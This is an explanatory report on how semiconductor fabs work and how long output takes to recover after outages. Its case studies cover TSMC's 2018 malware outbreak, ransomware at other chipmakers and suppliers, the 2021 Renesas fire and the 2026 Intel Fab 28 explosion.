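# What semiconductor fab outages reveal about the fragility of chip production

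## How does a chip factory work, and why can a short stop cost weeks of output?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many copies of the same circuit. An advanced fab costs roughly $20 billion, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a joint report by the consulting firm BCG and the American chipmakers' trade association, SIA. Fabs' products include AI accelerators, which train and run AI models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

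Malware, fires, explosions, contaminated materials, power cuts and earthquakes have all stopped fabs, and the affected companies have published how long output took to recover. Those accounts help show how a larger loss of chip production would play out, and whether it would delay an AI project more than losing the data centers where its chips run. Interpreting them requires some knowledge of how a fab works, because the length of a stop is a poor guide to how much output is lost.

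### A wafer's route through the fab

A wafer enters the fab blank. One machine, called a "tool" in the industry, coats it with an insulating or conducting material, and another adds a light-sensitive film. A lithography tool then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate to print one layer's pattern into the film. Other tools etch away whatever the film leaves bare, fire ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties, or lay down metal connections. The process then repeats for the next layer. According to *How microchips are made* by ASML, a Dutch company that builds lithography tools, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, all of which have to line up to within nanometers.

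The number of steps depends on the chip and on who is counting. BCG and SIA give a range of 400 to 1,400. A 2026 Tom's Hardware article on TSMC's expansion puts the number at about 5,000 but gives no breakdown. Newer processes and finer counting probably both contribute to the gap.

A wafer goes through the same kinds of operation many times during production. In *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026) used production records to follow 22 lots (batches of wafers that travel together) through a Seagate factory in the summer of 2025. The factory runs 200-millimeter wafers and is not a leading-edge chip fab, but the median route still had 646 steps. The 22 lots needed only 57 kinds of operation between them, so a wafer on the median route goes through each kind about eleven times on average.

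Engineers call this re-entrant flow. Fabs use the same machines for similar steps because they are so expensive, as *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, explains. So when one group of tools stops, wafers at every stage of completion back up behind it. Another tool in the group can't always take over. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a real fab of more than 1,000 machines, where some tools could not run operations that others in the same group could.

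Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to go through the fab, from entry to completion. BCG and SIA put the average at about 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. More recently, Koike (2025), chief executive of Rapidus, a Japanese startup that plans to make leading-edge chips, gave 120 days, or about 17 weeks, as today's standard in *Up and Running with Rapidus*. In *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, van Gerven (2025) took this to be the typical figure for 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation. The figure comes from Rapidus's own research, and the company has a reason to overstate it because it is promising a cycle time of 50 days.

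Still, 120 days falls within the BCG and SIA range. It also fits a rule of thumb from EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, of one to two days per patterned layer. At that rate, a hundred layers would take 100 to 200 days. Three to five months seems a reasonable range for the most advanced chips.

### Why the fab is always full of unfinished wafers

For most of those months, the wafer is not being processed. On the Seagate line, the average lot took 23.4 days. Processing took up only 20% of that time, and queueing in racks took another 29%. The rest included transport, loading, holds and rework. Half of the products covered in the doctoral thesis spent more than 70% of their time in the fab waiting.

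The waiting is partly a choice. Queueing theory has an approximation, Kingman's formula, for the average wait in front of a machine:

average wait ≈ V × u/(1 − u) × t

Here t is the time the machine needs for one job, u is the share of the time it is busy, and V measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. The middle term is 4 when a machine is busy 80% of the time and 19 when it is busy 95% of the time. Owners who have spent billions on tools want them busy, so they accept long queues. Rahman and colleagues point out that real fabs break the formula's assumptions, since wafers arrive in batches and return to the same machines repeatedly, so it is better for seeing the direction of the effect than for predicting a number. According to EmbeddedRelated, a fab could easily bring its cycle time close to the minimum by producing less.

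The part-finished wafers inside a fab at any moment are its work in progress. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, ties their number to the two quantities above:

work in progress = output rate × cycle time

The law holds for long-run averages, whatever happens inside the system. A fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of three months holds 300,000 unfinished wafers, equal to three months of output.

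Company accounts give a rough idea of this stock. EmbeddedRelated looked at eight makers of automotive and industrial chips and found that none dropped below 75 days of inventory, even during the shortage of 2021 and 2022. Inventories could stay that high during a shortage because accountants count unfinished wafers, which cannot yet be used in cars. TSMC reported 87 days in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). These figures also include raw materials and finished goods, so they do not measure cycle time.

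### Why a stop outlasts its cause

Even if the cause of a stoppage is over within a day, the fab may still be far from normal the next morning. The first reason is that freshly processed wafers deteriorate while they wait. Kalir and Mönch, of Intel and the University of Hagen, explain that process engineers limit the wait between certain steps because the surface otherwise starts to oxidize or picks up contamination. *ReflecSched* (2025), a paper on scheduling, describes similar limits inside tools that pass wafers between several chambers.

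In normal running, the fab's software releases a wafer into one of these time-limited stretches only if the wafer can get through in time. An unplanned stop catches some wafers partway. *Production Scheduling with Queue-time Constraints*, by Cho, Park and colleagues, describes how missed limits can lead to rework, scrap and longer cycle times. Wafers between these stretches should come through a pause unharmed, so two stops of the same length can spoil very different numbers of wafers.

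Fabs also need extremely clean air, because a single speck can ruin a chip. According to ASML, most chipmakers' cleanrooms allow no more than ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometers per cubic meter, and none larger. A clean, modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. If filtration fails or smoke gets in, the fab has to return the air and every surface it has touched to that standard before it can safely expose wafers again.

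Engineers also have to requalify the tools, which means running tests to show that each tool makes good chips again. This can be necessary even when nothing has broken. *A new CP-approach for a parallel machine scheduling problem with time constraints* (2019) describes a scheduling problem in which a tool that goes too long without running a given family of products must pass a qualification run before it can process that family again, and these runs usually take a long time. In ordinary production, this happens to only a few tools at a time. A stop across the whole fab could push hundreds of tools past their limits at once, and the same engineers would have to test them all.

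A repaired or new tool needs more than that. TSMC has used AI to compare and adjust the settings of newly installed machines, and Tom's Hardware reports that this cut the time needed to validate them and reach volume production by more than 20%. If the work moves to a sister fab instead, customers may have to requalify the chips because they come from a different line. TSMC runs its large sites on common recipes and tool settings, which should reduce that work.

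Replacing lost machines is probably often the slowest part of recovery. A fab uses more than 50 types of processing and testing equipment, much of it from specialist vendors. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that it works with its tool suppliers "well in advance" to prepare capacity, and that it therefore foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion. Such preparation helps with planned purchases, but a fab that loses a tool in a fire has to find a replacement that a supplier can spare, or wait for the supplier to build one.

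Even after the tools are running again, the fab takes time to return to a steady flow. Wafers have piled up in front of the tools that came back last, while tools further along have no wafers to process. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) note in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* that the effect of a local decision in a fab may show only after a long, complex chain of later decisions. In the Seagate records, the bottleneck moved from one kind of step to another within two months of ordinary production, and it would probably shift more after a stop.

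### Three kinds of damage

An outage can stop machines without damaging them, destroy machines, or spoil wafers. Each reduces output in a different way, and real incidents usually involve more than one.

If a stop damages no machines and spoils no wafers, the fab loses about as much output as it would have made in that time. The example fab, which makes 100,000 wafers a month, would lose 10,000 in a three-day stop. The 300,000 wafers already in production would come out three days late.

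The loss from spoiled wafers depends little on how long the stop lasts. If a fab loses a tenth of its work in progress, it loses 30,000 wafers, or nine days of full output, even if the machines paused for only an hour. A three-day stop would bring the total to 40,000 wafers, or twelve days. The replacements also have to start as blank silicon and go through the whole three-month process. A fab that lost all its work in progress but none of its tools could restart at once, but it would ship no new wafers for three months.

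(This way of counting treats a wafer that spoils in its first week like one that spoils in its last. For customers waiting on deliveries that is right. For the fab it is somewhat too harsh, because an early wafer has used up little machine time, and the tools it would have visited later are now free for other wafers. If the spoiled wafers were halfway through on average, the machine time wasted would be worth about 15,000 finished wafers rather than 30,000.)

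When machines are destroyed, a fab loses output every day until their replacements are installed and have passed their tests. If a fire destroys a quarter of the tools for a step that every wafer needs, and those tools were running close to their limit, the whole fab's output falls by about a quarter, or 25,000 wafers a month, even though nearly all its other machines still work. Over a four-month wait for new tools, the fab would lose as much output as in a complete one-month shutdown.

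### Four meanings of "recovered"

A company that reports its fab has recovered may mean any of four things:

1. Restart: some production is running again.
2. Full capacity: the fab is processing wafers at the rate it managed before the stop.
3. Normal shipments: customers are receiving chips at the usual rate.
4. Lost output made up: the fab has produced everything it would have produced without the stop, which is possible only if it has spare capacity.

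A fab can restart months before it returns to full capacity. Say the example fab stops on March 1, restarts on March 4, and climbs steadily back to full capacity on March 26. It loses three days of output during the stop. Over the next 22 days it runs at half its normal rate on average, so it loses another 11 days of output. The total loss is 14 days of output, or about 47,000 wafers, not counting spoiled wafers.

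The first wafers to enter at the full rate leave the fab in late June. They still need assembly and testing, which can take another six weeks according to an industry estimate quoted by EmbeddedRelated, so shipments may not be back to normal until early August. Making up the lost wafers would take longer. Depending on how it defined recovery, the company could accurately announce a recovery time of three days, three and a half weeks, or about five months.

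Recovery times in press releases are therefore an unreliable way to rank incidents. A fab that "recovered" in a week may have done worse than one that took three months, if the first company measured the time to restart and the second measured the time to normal shipments. The four points can also come out of order, because many chipmakers keep a die bank, which is a stock of finished but unpackaged wafers. Pericom told its shareholders in 2013 that it could turn its die bank into finished products in three weeks or less. A company with enough of these wafers can keep shipping normally while its fab is still waiting for tools.

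## How long did TSMC take to recover from the 2018 malware outbreak?

TSMC had all the affected tools running again within three days of the August 2018 malware outbreak. Shipments took longer, and the company had made up about three-quarters of the delayed ones by the end of September. TSMC had encountered viruses before, but its chief financial officer, Lora Ho, said none had affected its production lines, according to Fortune's *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus* (2018).

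### Friday evening to Monday

The virus reached computers and fab tools in Taiwan on the evening of Friday, August 3. By Saturday TSMC had contained it and found a fix. In a statement quoted in CDRinfo's *TSMC's Computers Infected by Virus* (2018), the company said some fabs were already back to normal and the others would be within a day.

That forecast was a little optimistic. At 14:00 on Sunday, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools and expected to finish on Monday, August 6 (TSMC, 2018). It did, according to its annual report. Chen reported in the Taipei Times that the fabs making 7-nanometer chips, then the company's most advanced, took the longest.

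News reports described a two-day halt in production. TSMC described the outbreak in milder terms, saying the degree of infection varied by fab. The company said it had recovered 80% of the affected tools but not how many were affected, so the share of its capacity that stopped is unclear.

The malware was a variant of WannaCry, a self-spreading program that had infected more than 200,000 users worldwide in 2017, encrypting their files and demanding payment. It arrived on a new tool, which staff should have checked for viruses in isolation before connecting it to the company network. They skipped the check, and TSMC's firewalls failed to stop the virus from spreading to other tools and fabs.

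Rumors of a hacking attack spread quickly, and TSMC denied them. SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt* quotes the chief executive, C.C. Wei, as telling reporters, "This is purely our negligence." Chang and Hsu (2018) reported in *Virus not result of deliberate attack* that Wei also ruled out sabotage by a disgruntled employee. TSMC had received no ransom demand, and the virus had not encrypted any of its data. Those details fit an accident better than extortion, but they all come from TSMC, and outsiders could not easily have told a deliberate outage from a mistake that weekend.

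### What the outbreak cost

On August 5, TSMC estimated that the outbreak would cut third-quarter revenue by about 3% and gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by about one percentage point. A day later it lowered the estimated revenue loss to 2%, or about $170 million, and kept the margin estimate.

Those percentages are about what a short stop would produce if it did no further harm. If every wafer comes out two days late, the deliveries due in the last two days of September slip into October, and two days is about 2% of a quarter. (The match is only rough, because the outbreak did not hit every fab equally and some wafers sell for far more than others.)

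In October, TSMC reported that it had made up about 75% of the affected shipments before the quarter ended. Revenue for the quarter was $8.49 billion, within the $8.45 billion to $8.55 billion the company had forecast before the outbreak. Based on TSMC's estimate that the outbreak affected 2% of the quarter's revenue, the remaining shipments were worth roughly $40 million.

In TSMC's *Q3 FY2018 Earnings Call Transcript* (2018), Ho credited the catch-up for the better result but did not explain in the prepared remarks how the fabs had managed it. They may have had spare capacity. They may also have moved the late wafers ahead of others in the queue, which gets urgent orders out on time but delays other orders.

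TSMC had forecast in August that it would recover the delayed shipments in the fourth quarter. It probably did, but its results do not confirm it. TSMC (2019) announced fourth-quarter revenue of $9.40 billion, exactly in the middle of the range it had given in October. That range was $100 million wide, more than twice the value of the outstanding shipments. The prepared remarks in *TSM Q4 2018 Earnings Call* (2019) mention the virus only as part of the explanation for the improved gross margin.

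TSMC grew 6.5% in 2018, short of the 7% to 9% it had forecast in July. It blamed weak demand from cryptocurrency miners. The shipments still delayed by the virus were worth only about 0.1% of a year's revenue, so the virus can't have been the main reason for the shortfall.

The lasting cost was NT$2.6 billion (US$85 million), which TSMC booked as a production cost. This was almost exactly 1% of the quarter's revenue, so the margin estimate from the first weekend was accurate. Five months later, a batch of bad photoresist, the light-sensitive film used to print circuits, cost TSMC NT$3.4 billion, according to its 2019 accounts.

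### Why it took days and not months

The malware broke no equipment, so TSMC did not have to wait for suppliers to build replacements. Its engineers had a working fix by Saturday and could apply it to one tool after another. The company also found its data intact, so it did not have to reconstruct the settings for hundreds of processing steps. The remaining work took time mainly because there were so many tools. TSMC had installed tens of thousands over the years, and its staff had to clean each infected one and presumably test it before sending wafers through.

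The case is a poor guide to malware designed to damage equipment or corrupt production data. WannaCry was a general-purpose program that spread to ordinary computers everywhere, and TSMC's tools malfunctioned because it happened to reach them. If it had physically damaged the tools, recovery would have depended on how soon parts and replacement machines arrived, as it does after a fire. If it had corrupted production data, engineers would have had to work out which settings they could still trust, and which of several months' worth of unfinished wafers were still good, before they could safely return to normal. Three days is probably near the lower end of the time a fab would need to recover from serious malware.

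### Other chipmakers hit by malware

Two smaller contract chipmakers had to halt their own production in 2020. X-FAB, which makes chips for cars, industry and medical devices at six sites in Europe, Malaysia and the United States, shut down all its IT systems and production lines after a ransomware attack on July 5. Eight days later it had restarted one site and expected the rest to follow within another week (X-FAB, 2020). It checked its unfinished wafers and did not expect the sudden stop to have damaged them. Its computers were still so disrupted that it had to announce this through an outside press service, and it postponed its quarterly results by four weeks.

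This stop was much longer than TSMC's, yet X-FAB expected to lose no revenue in the third quarter. The pandemic had cut new orders by a third in the quarter before the attack, and the company had already planned to close its fabs for two weeks later that summer to save money, so it brought the closure forward. In October, X-FAB reported that its sites had carried out all their orders and caught up on any delays. Revenue was also within its forecast, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the company made the forecast seven weeks after the attack.

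Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company, found that intruders had been active on some of its systems around the beginning of September 2020 and shut down its Israeli and American fabs as a precaution. All of them were able to operate again in less than a week, and the unfinished wafers were undamaged. Even so, the company lost between eight and twelve days of new wafer starts (Tower Semiconductor, 2020), and its chief executive, Russell Ellwanger, told investors that the fabs had lost "multiple weeks" of full activity.

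Ellwanger's explanation is a rare public account of how a short stoppage becomes a longer disruption. Staff had moved wafers by hand to points in the process where they could wait safely, which saved the wafers but left the line unbalanced when production restarted. Because it was also the last month of the quarter and customers wanted their chips, Tower prioritized finishing wafers that were nearly done over starting new ones.

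The attack therefore reduced revenue in the following quarter. Tower forecast revenue of $340 million for the fourth quarter of 2020, 10% more than in the third quarter, and Ellwanger said the figure would have been higher without the attack. On paper, the company had spare capacity to catch up, since the fabs it had stopped ran at only 50% to 70% of capacity that quarter, although the stop itself had lowered those figures. But fabs have long cycle times, so extra starts in October or November could do little to increase deliveries before the end of December.

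X-FAB's fabs were shut down for longer than Tower's but appear to have lost less, mainly because X-FAB had few orders to fill. Something similar happened at Microchip Technology, an American company that discovered an attack in August 2024. Microchip Technology (2024) told investors that some of its plants were running below normal levels and that it was having trouble filling orders. Yet sales for the quarter came to $1.164 billion, slightly above the $1.150 billion midpoint of its pre-attack forecast. Without a $13.3 million legal settlement, sales would have almost exactly matched that midpoint. Microchip Technology's sales were down 48% from a year earlier, so it probably had plenty of idle capacity and stock. A fab making scarce AI chips would have neither, so Tower's experience is the better guide to what such a fab could expect.

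### Attacks on the companies that supply fabs

Malware can also affect chip production through equipment suppliers. MKS Instruments, an American firm whose products control the processes inside chipmaking tools, discovered ransomware in February 2023 and suspended work at some of its plants. It had expected revenue of about $1 billion that quarter and warned that the attack would reduce it by at least $200 million, according to Manufacturing Dive. Revenue came to $794 million. By early May, the company had restored its operations and was on track to recover most of the missing revenue by the end of June (MKS Instruments, 2023).

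A fifth of a quarter's revenue is about 18 days of sales, far more than TSMC lost. MKS's customers suffered too. Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking tools, warned that a cyberattack on a supplier would cost it about $250 million in the following quarter. It did not name the supplier, but observers identified it as MKS (Clarke, 2023, *US$250 million ‘negative impact’ at Applied linked to cyberattack*). The attack delayed new equipment, so fabs that already had their tools could keep running, but a fab that was expanding or replacing machines after an accident might have had to wait.

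More recent attacks have had less visible effects. Advantest, a Japanese company that makes machines for testing finished chips, detected ransomware on February 15, 2026 and isolated the affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026). When Infosecurity Magazine published *Leading Semiconductor Supplier Advantest Hit by Ransomware Attack*, the company had not confirmed any effect on customers. ThaiCERT's *Tata Electronics Confirms Cyberattack After World Leaks Claims Theft* (2026) reports that Tata Electronics, an Indian maker of electronics and chip components, confirmed an attack on its internal systems in June 2026 after a group claimed to have stolen its data. Tata said that its operations had continued normally.

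Attempted cyberattacks are becoming more common across manufacturing. The security firm Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups targeting industrial organizations in 2025, nearly 50% more than the year before, and about 3,300 victims, The Record reported.

### Security standards for fab tools

After the outbreak, TSMC introduced an automated system to keep staff from connecting unchecked tools and tightened the firewalls between fabs. Older machines were harder to secure. Wei explained in 2018 that installing security updates on a fab tool requires its supplier's help and a pause in production, so it was difficult to keep every machine up to date.

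A chipmaker can't solve that problem alone, and in 2022 the industry association SEMI published two standards that put part of the burden on suppliers. TSMC led the work on SEMI E187, which sets minimum security requirements for the tools themselves. SEMI lists twelve, on subjects including secure operating systems, updates, access control and logging. Intel and the software company Cimetrix led the work on SEMI E188. According to SEMI, it aims to keep malware out when a supplier installs a new tool, which is when TSMC's outbreak began, and during later repairs, updates and maintenance. A newer standard, E191, covers how a tool's computers report which operating system they are running, which should make it easier for a fab to find computers with outdated systems.

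Most of the evidence of use concerns E187. According to SEMI, chipmakers began writing it into purchase contracts in 2023. Manufacturing Dive reported that by August 2025 many leading manufacturers, including TSMC, required it in purchases. Cho's *Expanding on Taiwan's SEMI E187 Development* ranks it as SEMI's second best-selling standard in both 2022 and 2023. Those sales show interest, but a company can buy the document without building a tool that complies.

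Certification is a better test, and Taiwan now has an official scheme. Its first version dates from March 2026. Under the *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI, 2026), an accredited laboratory tests the equipment and a separate body decides whether to certify it. Certificates last three years.

Even a strictly enforced purchasing rule would take a long time to change a whole fab, because it covers new tools and fabs often keep their machines for decades. Secure tools also might not have kept X-FAB or Tower running in 2020, because both companies shut down their fabs as a precaution while they dealt with intruders in their IT systems. Better-protected tools might make a company confident enough to keep its production lines running during such an attack, provided the lines can run without the systems it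 has had to switch off.

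## Why did the 2021 Renesas fire take three months to repair, and how do other fires and explosions compare?

Renesas Electronics, a Japanese maker of chips for cars and industrial equipment, needed 97 days to return its Naka fab to full capacity after a fire in March 2021. Cleaning the building took the first three weeks. After that, the pace depended mainly on replacement machines, the last of which arrived ten weeks after the fire and took another four weeks to start up. Renesas had to rebuild part of the fab, whereas TSMC only had to clean up its software after its 2018 outage. Renesas also published figures during the repair.

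### A small fire in a large building

The fire started at 2:47 a.m. on March 19 in a machine that plates wafers with copper, and it was out by 8:12. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021), it burned about 600 square meters, or 5% of the N3 building's first-floor cleanroom. It also burned 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building, and damaged pure water and air conditioning equipment. No employees were injured.

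All production in N3 stopped. The fire did not reach the second floor, but Renesas ran the two floors as a single line, so neither could make chips alone. A separate line for smaller wafers, in another building on the site, kept running.

The damage was worse than Renesas first thought. By March 30, staff had inspected more than 90% of the first-floor machines and found another 12 that the fire had affected, which brought the total to 23 (*UPDATE 4*, 2021), or roughly 4% of the machines in the building. Renesas had also needed to reinforce beams in the cleanroom, although it had initially reported no damage to the building. However, about three-quarters of the work in progress had survived and could still become finished chips.

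### Cleaning first, then machines

Renesas had to restore the cleanroom first, because a fab can't process wafers in sooty air. The flames had reached only a twentieth of the floor, but smoke had spread well beyond the burned area. Workers cleaned the floor, walls and ceiling, as well as the spaces below the floor and above the ceiling, and replaced the air filters. As many as 1,600 people a day came to help from equipment makers, materials suppliers, construction firms and other partner companies. Renesas announced in *UPDATE 5* (2021) that the cleanroom was running again on the evening of April 9, 21 days after the fire.

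Two days after the fire, Renesas set a target of restarting production within one month. It narrowly met that target, restarting on April 17, 29 days after the fire. Capacity was then just under 10% of the pre-fire level, according to *UPDATE 6* (2021).

This seems very low, given that about 96% of the building's machines had escaped damage. Part of the reason is probably that hundreds of machines had to be requalified after standing idle for a month. The rest is that the damage was uneven. For example, the fire had disabled three of the building's seven copper-plating machines, and a line can run no faster than its scarcest group of tools allows.

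Renesas expected to have replacements for 17 of the 23 damaged machines by the end of April. It could do without four others in the short term, because some of the new machines were faster than the old ones and other factories could take over part of the work. It expected a replacement for one of the remaining two in May and was still negotiating a delivery date for the other.

On that basis, Renesas aimed for 30% of capacity within a week of restarting, 50% by the end of April and 100% by the end of May. The loss estimates in its March 30 notice had assumed that capacity would return within a month and a half to two months, or by about May 19, so the end-of-May target was probably a small delay. Bloomberg's *Renesas Aims to Resume Full Production at Fire-Hit Plant in May* presented it as an improvement on an earlier plan to reach full capacity in about 100 days. In the notice, the 100 days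 referred to shipments, so the recovery of capacity had probably been confused with the recovery of shipments.

Renesas soon fell behind. On April 28, its chief executive, Hidetoshi Shibata, told investors that the building was running at a little under 40% (summary of Renesas' *First Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call*, 2021). He said the company knew where the bottlenecks were and hoped to catch up in early May. An electrical panel gave off smoke on April 21, but production resumed the same day (*UPDATE 7*, 2021), so this can't explain much of the gap.

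Renesas missed its end-of-May target because one machine, a polisher that flattens the wafer's surface between layers, arrived only on May 27. The company finished May at 88% of capacity and expected to have the polisher working by mid-June (*UPDATE 9*, 2021). Reuters reported the new date on June 1 in *Japan's Renesas sees fire-damaged chip plant back to full capacity by mid-June*. The building did not reach 100% until the evening of June 24 (*UPDATE 10*, 2021).

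The polisher took four weeks to go from delivery to full production, which would have included installation, adjustment and requalification. That was probably not slow, since it was the only machine Renesas was still waiting for and suppliers had been helping on a large scale since March.

### How much output did the fire cost?

Adding up the daily shortfall gives an estimate of the lost output. Renesas disclosed its capacity on only a few dates, so the calculation below assumes that capacity rose steadily between them.

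| Period in 2021 | Length | Average capacity | Days of output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 19 to April 17 | 29 days | 0% | 29.0 |
| April 17 to April 28 | 11 days | 25% | 8.3 |
| April 28 to May 31 | 33 days | 64% | 11.9 |
| May 31 to June 24 | 24 days | 94% | 1.4 |
| Total | 97 days | | 50.6 |

Renesas lost about 51 days of output to the fire, a little over half the time it took to return to full capacity. It missed its April targets, but meeting them would have reduced the loss only to about 49 days.

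The bigger uncertainty is May, because there are figures only for the start and end of the month. The total is about 45 days if most of May's improvement came in roughly the first ten days, and closer to 56 if most of it came in the last ten.

More than half of the lost output came before the fab restarted production. The delay after May, which made the headlines, accounted for less than a day and a half of output, or nearly three days if capacity stayed at 88% until the polisher was ready. If Renesas had reached full capacity on May 31 as planned, the fire would have been called a ten-week outage rather than a three-month one, but customers would hardly have noticed the difference.

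The table leaves out the spoiled wafers, which were about a quarter of Renesas's work in progress. If a wafer took two to three months to process, that was another 15 to 23 days of output, which would bring the total to roughly 65 to 75 days. Counting only the wasted machine time would add about half as much.

Sales figures provide a rough check. Renesas' *2Q 2021 Presentation* (2021) puts the reduction in shipments from April to June at ¥18.7 billion (about $170 million), before any measures to make up for it. The building normally produced about ¥13 billion of chips a month, so the reduction equaled about 44 days of production. Renesas forecast that production from July to September would fall short of pre-fire capacity by another 0.2 months' worth, or six days, bringing the total to about 50 days.

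The match with the table is partly luck, since one of these numbers measures sales and the other production. The sales figures are no higher, even though they should reflect the spoiled wafers, probably because Renesas was already making up some of the loss by the summer.

### When did customers get their chips?

Shipments took about seven weeks longer to recover than capacity. Renesas first planned to ship the surviving wafers in two batches, beginning about 60 and 90 days after the fire, and to return shipments to normal after about 100 days. In April it added seven to ten days to this. In June it moved the date for normal shipments to the third week of July, which would have been about 122 days after the fire.

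It missed that date too. On July 29, day 132, shipments were still at about 90% of the pre-fire level because of a series of manufacturing equipment problems, Shibata said in Renesas' *Second Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021). He now expected shipments to be well above the pre-fire level by mid-August, about day 150. On that forecast, customers would wait roughly five months after the fire for normal deliveries, even though the fab had restarted within a month.

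Shibata also said that the building was finishing wafers at about 30% above its regular capacity that week. At that rate, it would have needed five and a half months to make up 51 days of lost output. One week is weak evidence that it could have sustained the rate, because wafers had been accumulating inside the building for weeks and some of the surge may have been that backlog coming out. Renesas' forecast for the quarter was slightly below pre-fire capacity, which suggests that it did not expect to catch up before October.

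About two-thirds of the products made in N3 could technically be made elsewhere, either in Renesas' other fabs or by contract manufacturers, but the worldwide chip shortage left those factories with little spare capacity. Between April and June, Renesas recovered ¥6 billion of sales, or about a third of what it had lost, by making products elsewhere, selling from stock and buying scarce materials faster.

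Renesas expected to spend about ¥28 billion ($257 million) on replacement machines and other equipment to stabilize production, more than the net ¥12.6 billion in second-quarter revenue that it lost to the fire. The fire reduced operating profit in the first half of the year by about ¥21.7 billion, less than the ¥23.9 billion that Renesas had predicted in *UPDATE 8* (2021). Demand was so strong that the company's total revenue for the quarter still rose 7% from the previous one, even though one of its main fabs had been down.

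### What carmakers lost

Carmakers stood to lose much more. Distributors held only about a month's stock of the affected chips, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Renesas Fire Worse Than Anticipated, 3-Month Restart Prompts Production Cuts*. Toyota and Nissan were already planning to cut production, and Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought chip stocks could take three to six months to recover.

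At the end of March, the Japanese brokerage Nomura forecast that carmakers worldwide would build 1.6 million fewer vehicles between April and June, a drop of about 7%. Kwon and Lee, in *[Car Semiconductor Shock] Global Car Production Volume Down 7% in Q2*, attribute the forecast drop to the fire, but it was probably not the only cause, because carmakers were already short of chips when it started.

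Daiwa Institute of Research (2021) wrote at the end of June that the fire would hold back the recovery in Japanese car production until around July. This separates the fire's effect from that of the general shortage, but doesn't estimate how many vehicles were affected.

The fire probably cost carmakers far more in sales than it cost Renesas. If it caused only a tenth of the lost production in Nomura's figure, and each car sold for $20,000, the lost vehicles would have been worth $3.2 billion. Renesas' net loss of sales that quarter was about $115 million. Carmakers might have built many of those vehicles later, so the comparison exaggerates the permanent damage. But one missing chip can keep a car from being delivered, so the price of the lost chips is a poor guide to the cost of a shortage.

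### The explosion at Intel's Fab 28

On October 14, 2026, a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading it from a truck at Fab 28, Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killing two workers and injuring a third. Fab 28 makes laptop and server processors on the Intel 7 process, which was already short of capacity, as Hsiao (2026) noted in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*.

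Intel did not explain what had happened to production until its earnings call two weeks later. Its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said then that the fab had been shut down for about two weeks and that he expected it to restart by the end of that week. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* reported an expected revenue loss of about $600 million across the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

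About half of that falls in the fourth quarter, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). That half is roughly 2% of the revenue Intel forecast for the quarter. TSMC's first estimates for the 2018 malware outbreak were similar in size, but TSMC made up most of its delayed shipments before the quarter ended, whereas Intel expected to lose the same amount again the next quarter.

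Because of the long cycle time, wafers near the start of the process in October would not have become finished processors until the new year, and some may never be finished. Zinsner said Intel was still working out which wafers in the line it could use, and he called the assessment preliminary. If many are spoiled, the fab will have lost considerably more than two weeks of output.

It is unclear whether production restarted on schedule. Zinsner expected the fab to be running by November 1 but did not guarantee it, and Globes still reported the restart as a forecast that day. NEWSru.co.il's *Intel возобновил работы по строительству нового завода в Кирьят-Гате* (2026) reported on December 3 that Intel had resumed construction of a new fab in Kiryat Gat, based on drone footage from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That makes it less likely that the whole site is still closed, but construction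 could continue even if the old fab were not making chips.

If the restart went to plan, the stop lasted about 17 days, much shorter than the 29 days at Renesas. This suggests that most of the fab's machines survived, since replacing many of them would normally take longer. The Renesas fire almost certainly halted production for longer, but Tom's Hardware called the explosion "the most devastating semiconductor fab disruption in recent history." That may be fair in terms of the deaths and perhaps the money, because Intel's processors are expensive.

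Intel's share price is also a poor guide. It fell by nearly 30% in two days after the earnings call, but Intel had also forecast weak PC sales, which it blamed partly on a shortage of memory chips.

### Other fires in 2026

Several semiconductor plants, including Fab 28, had accidents that year. Fires at four other companies between June and October make the usual range clearer, although little public information is available about most of them.

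The mildest incident was a fire late on August 27 at a Taoyuan plant owned by Vanguard International Semiconductor, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. The company said the next day that operations were little affected, according to Focus Taiwan's *Operations little affected by fire at Taoyuan plant* (2026). Early statements like this need some caution, because Renesas' count of damaged machines doubled in nine days. But Renesas knew at once that its line had stopped, and Vanguard evidently had no stoppage to report.

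Episil-Precision, also Taiwanese, grows thin layers of crystal on wafers before they go to a fab. A fire on October 28 hit one of its five sites, which accounts for less than 10% of its capacity. Huang (2026) reported in *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity* that the company planned to restart the lines within two weeks. Even if the restart took a month, the company would lose less than a tenth of a month's output, and its other sites might make up some of that. Spreading production across several sites limits how much output a single fire can stop.

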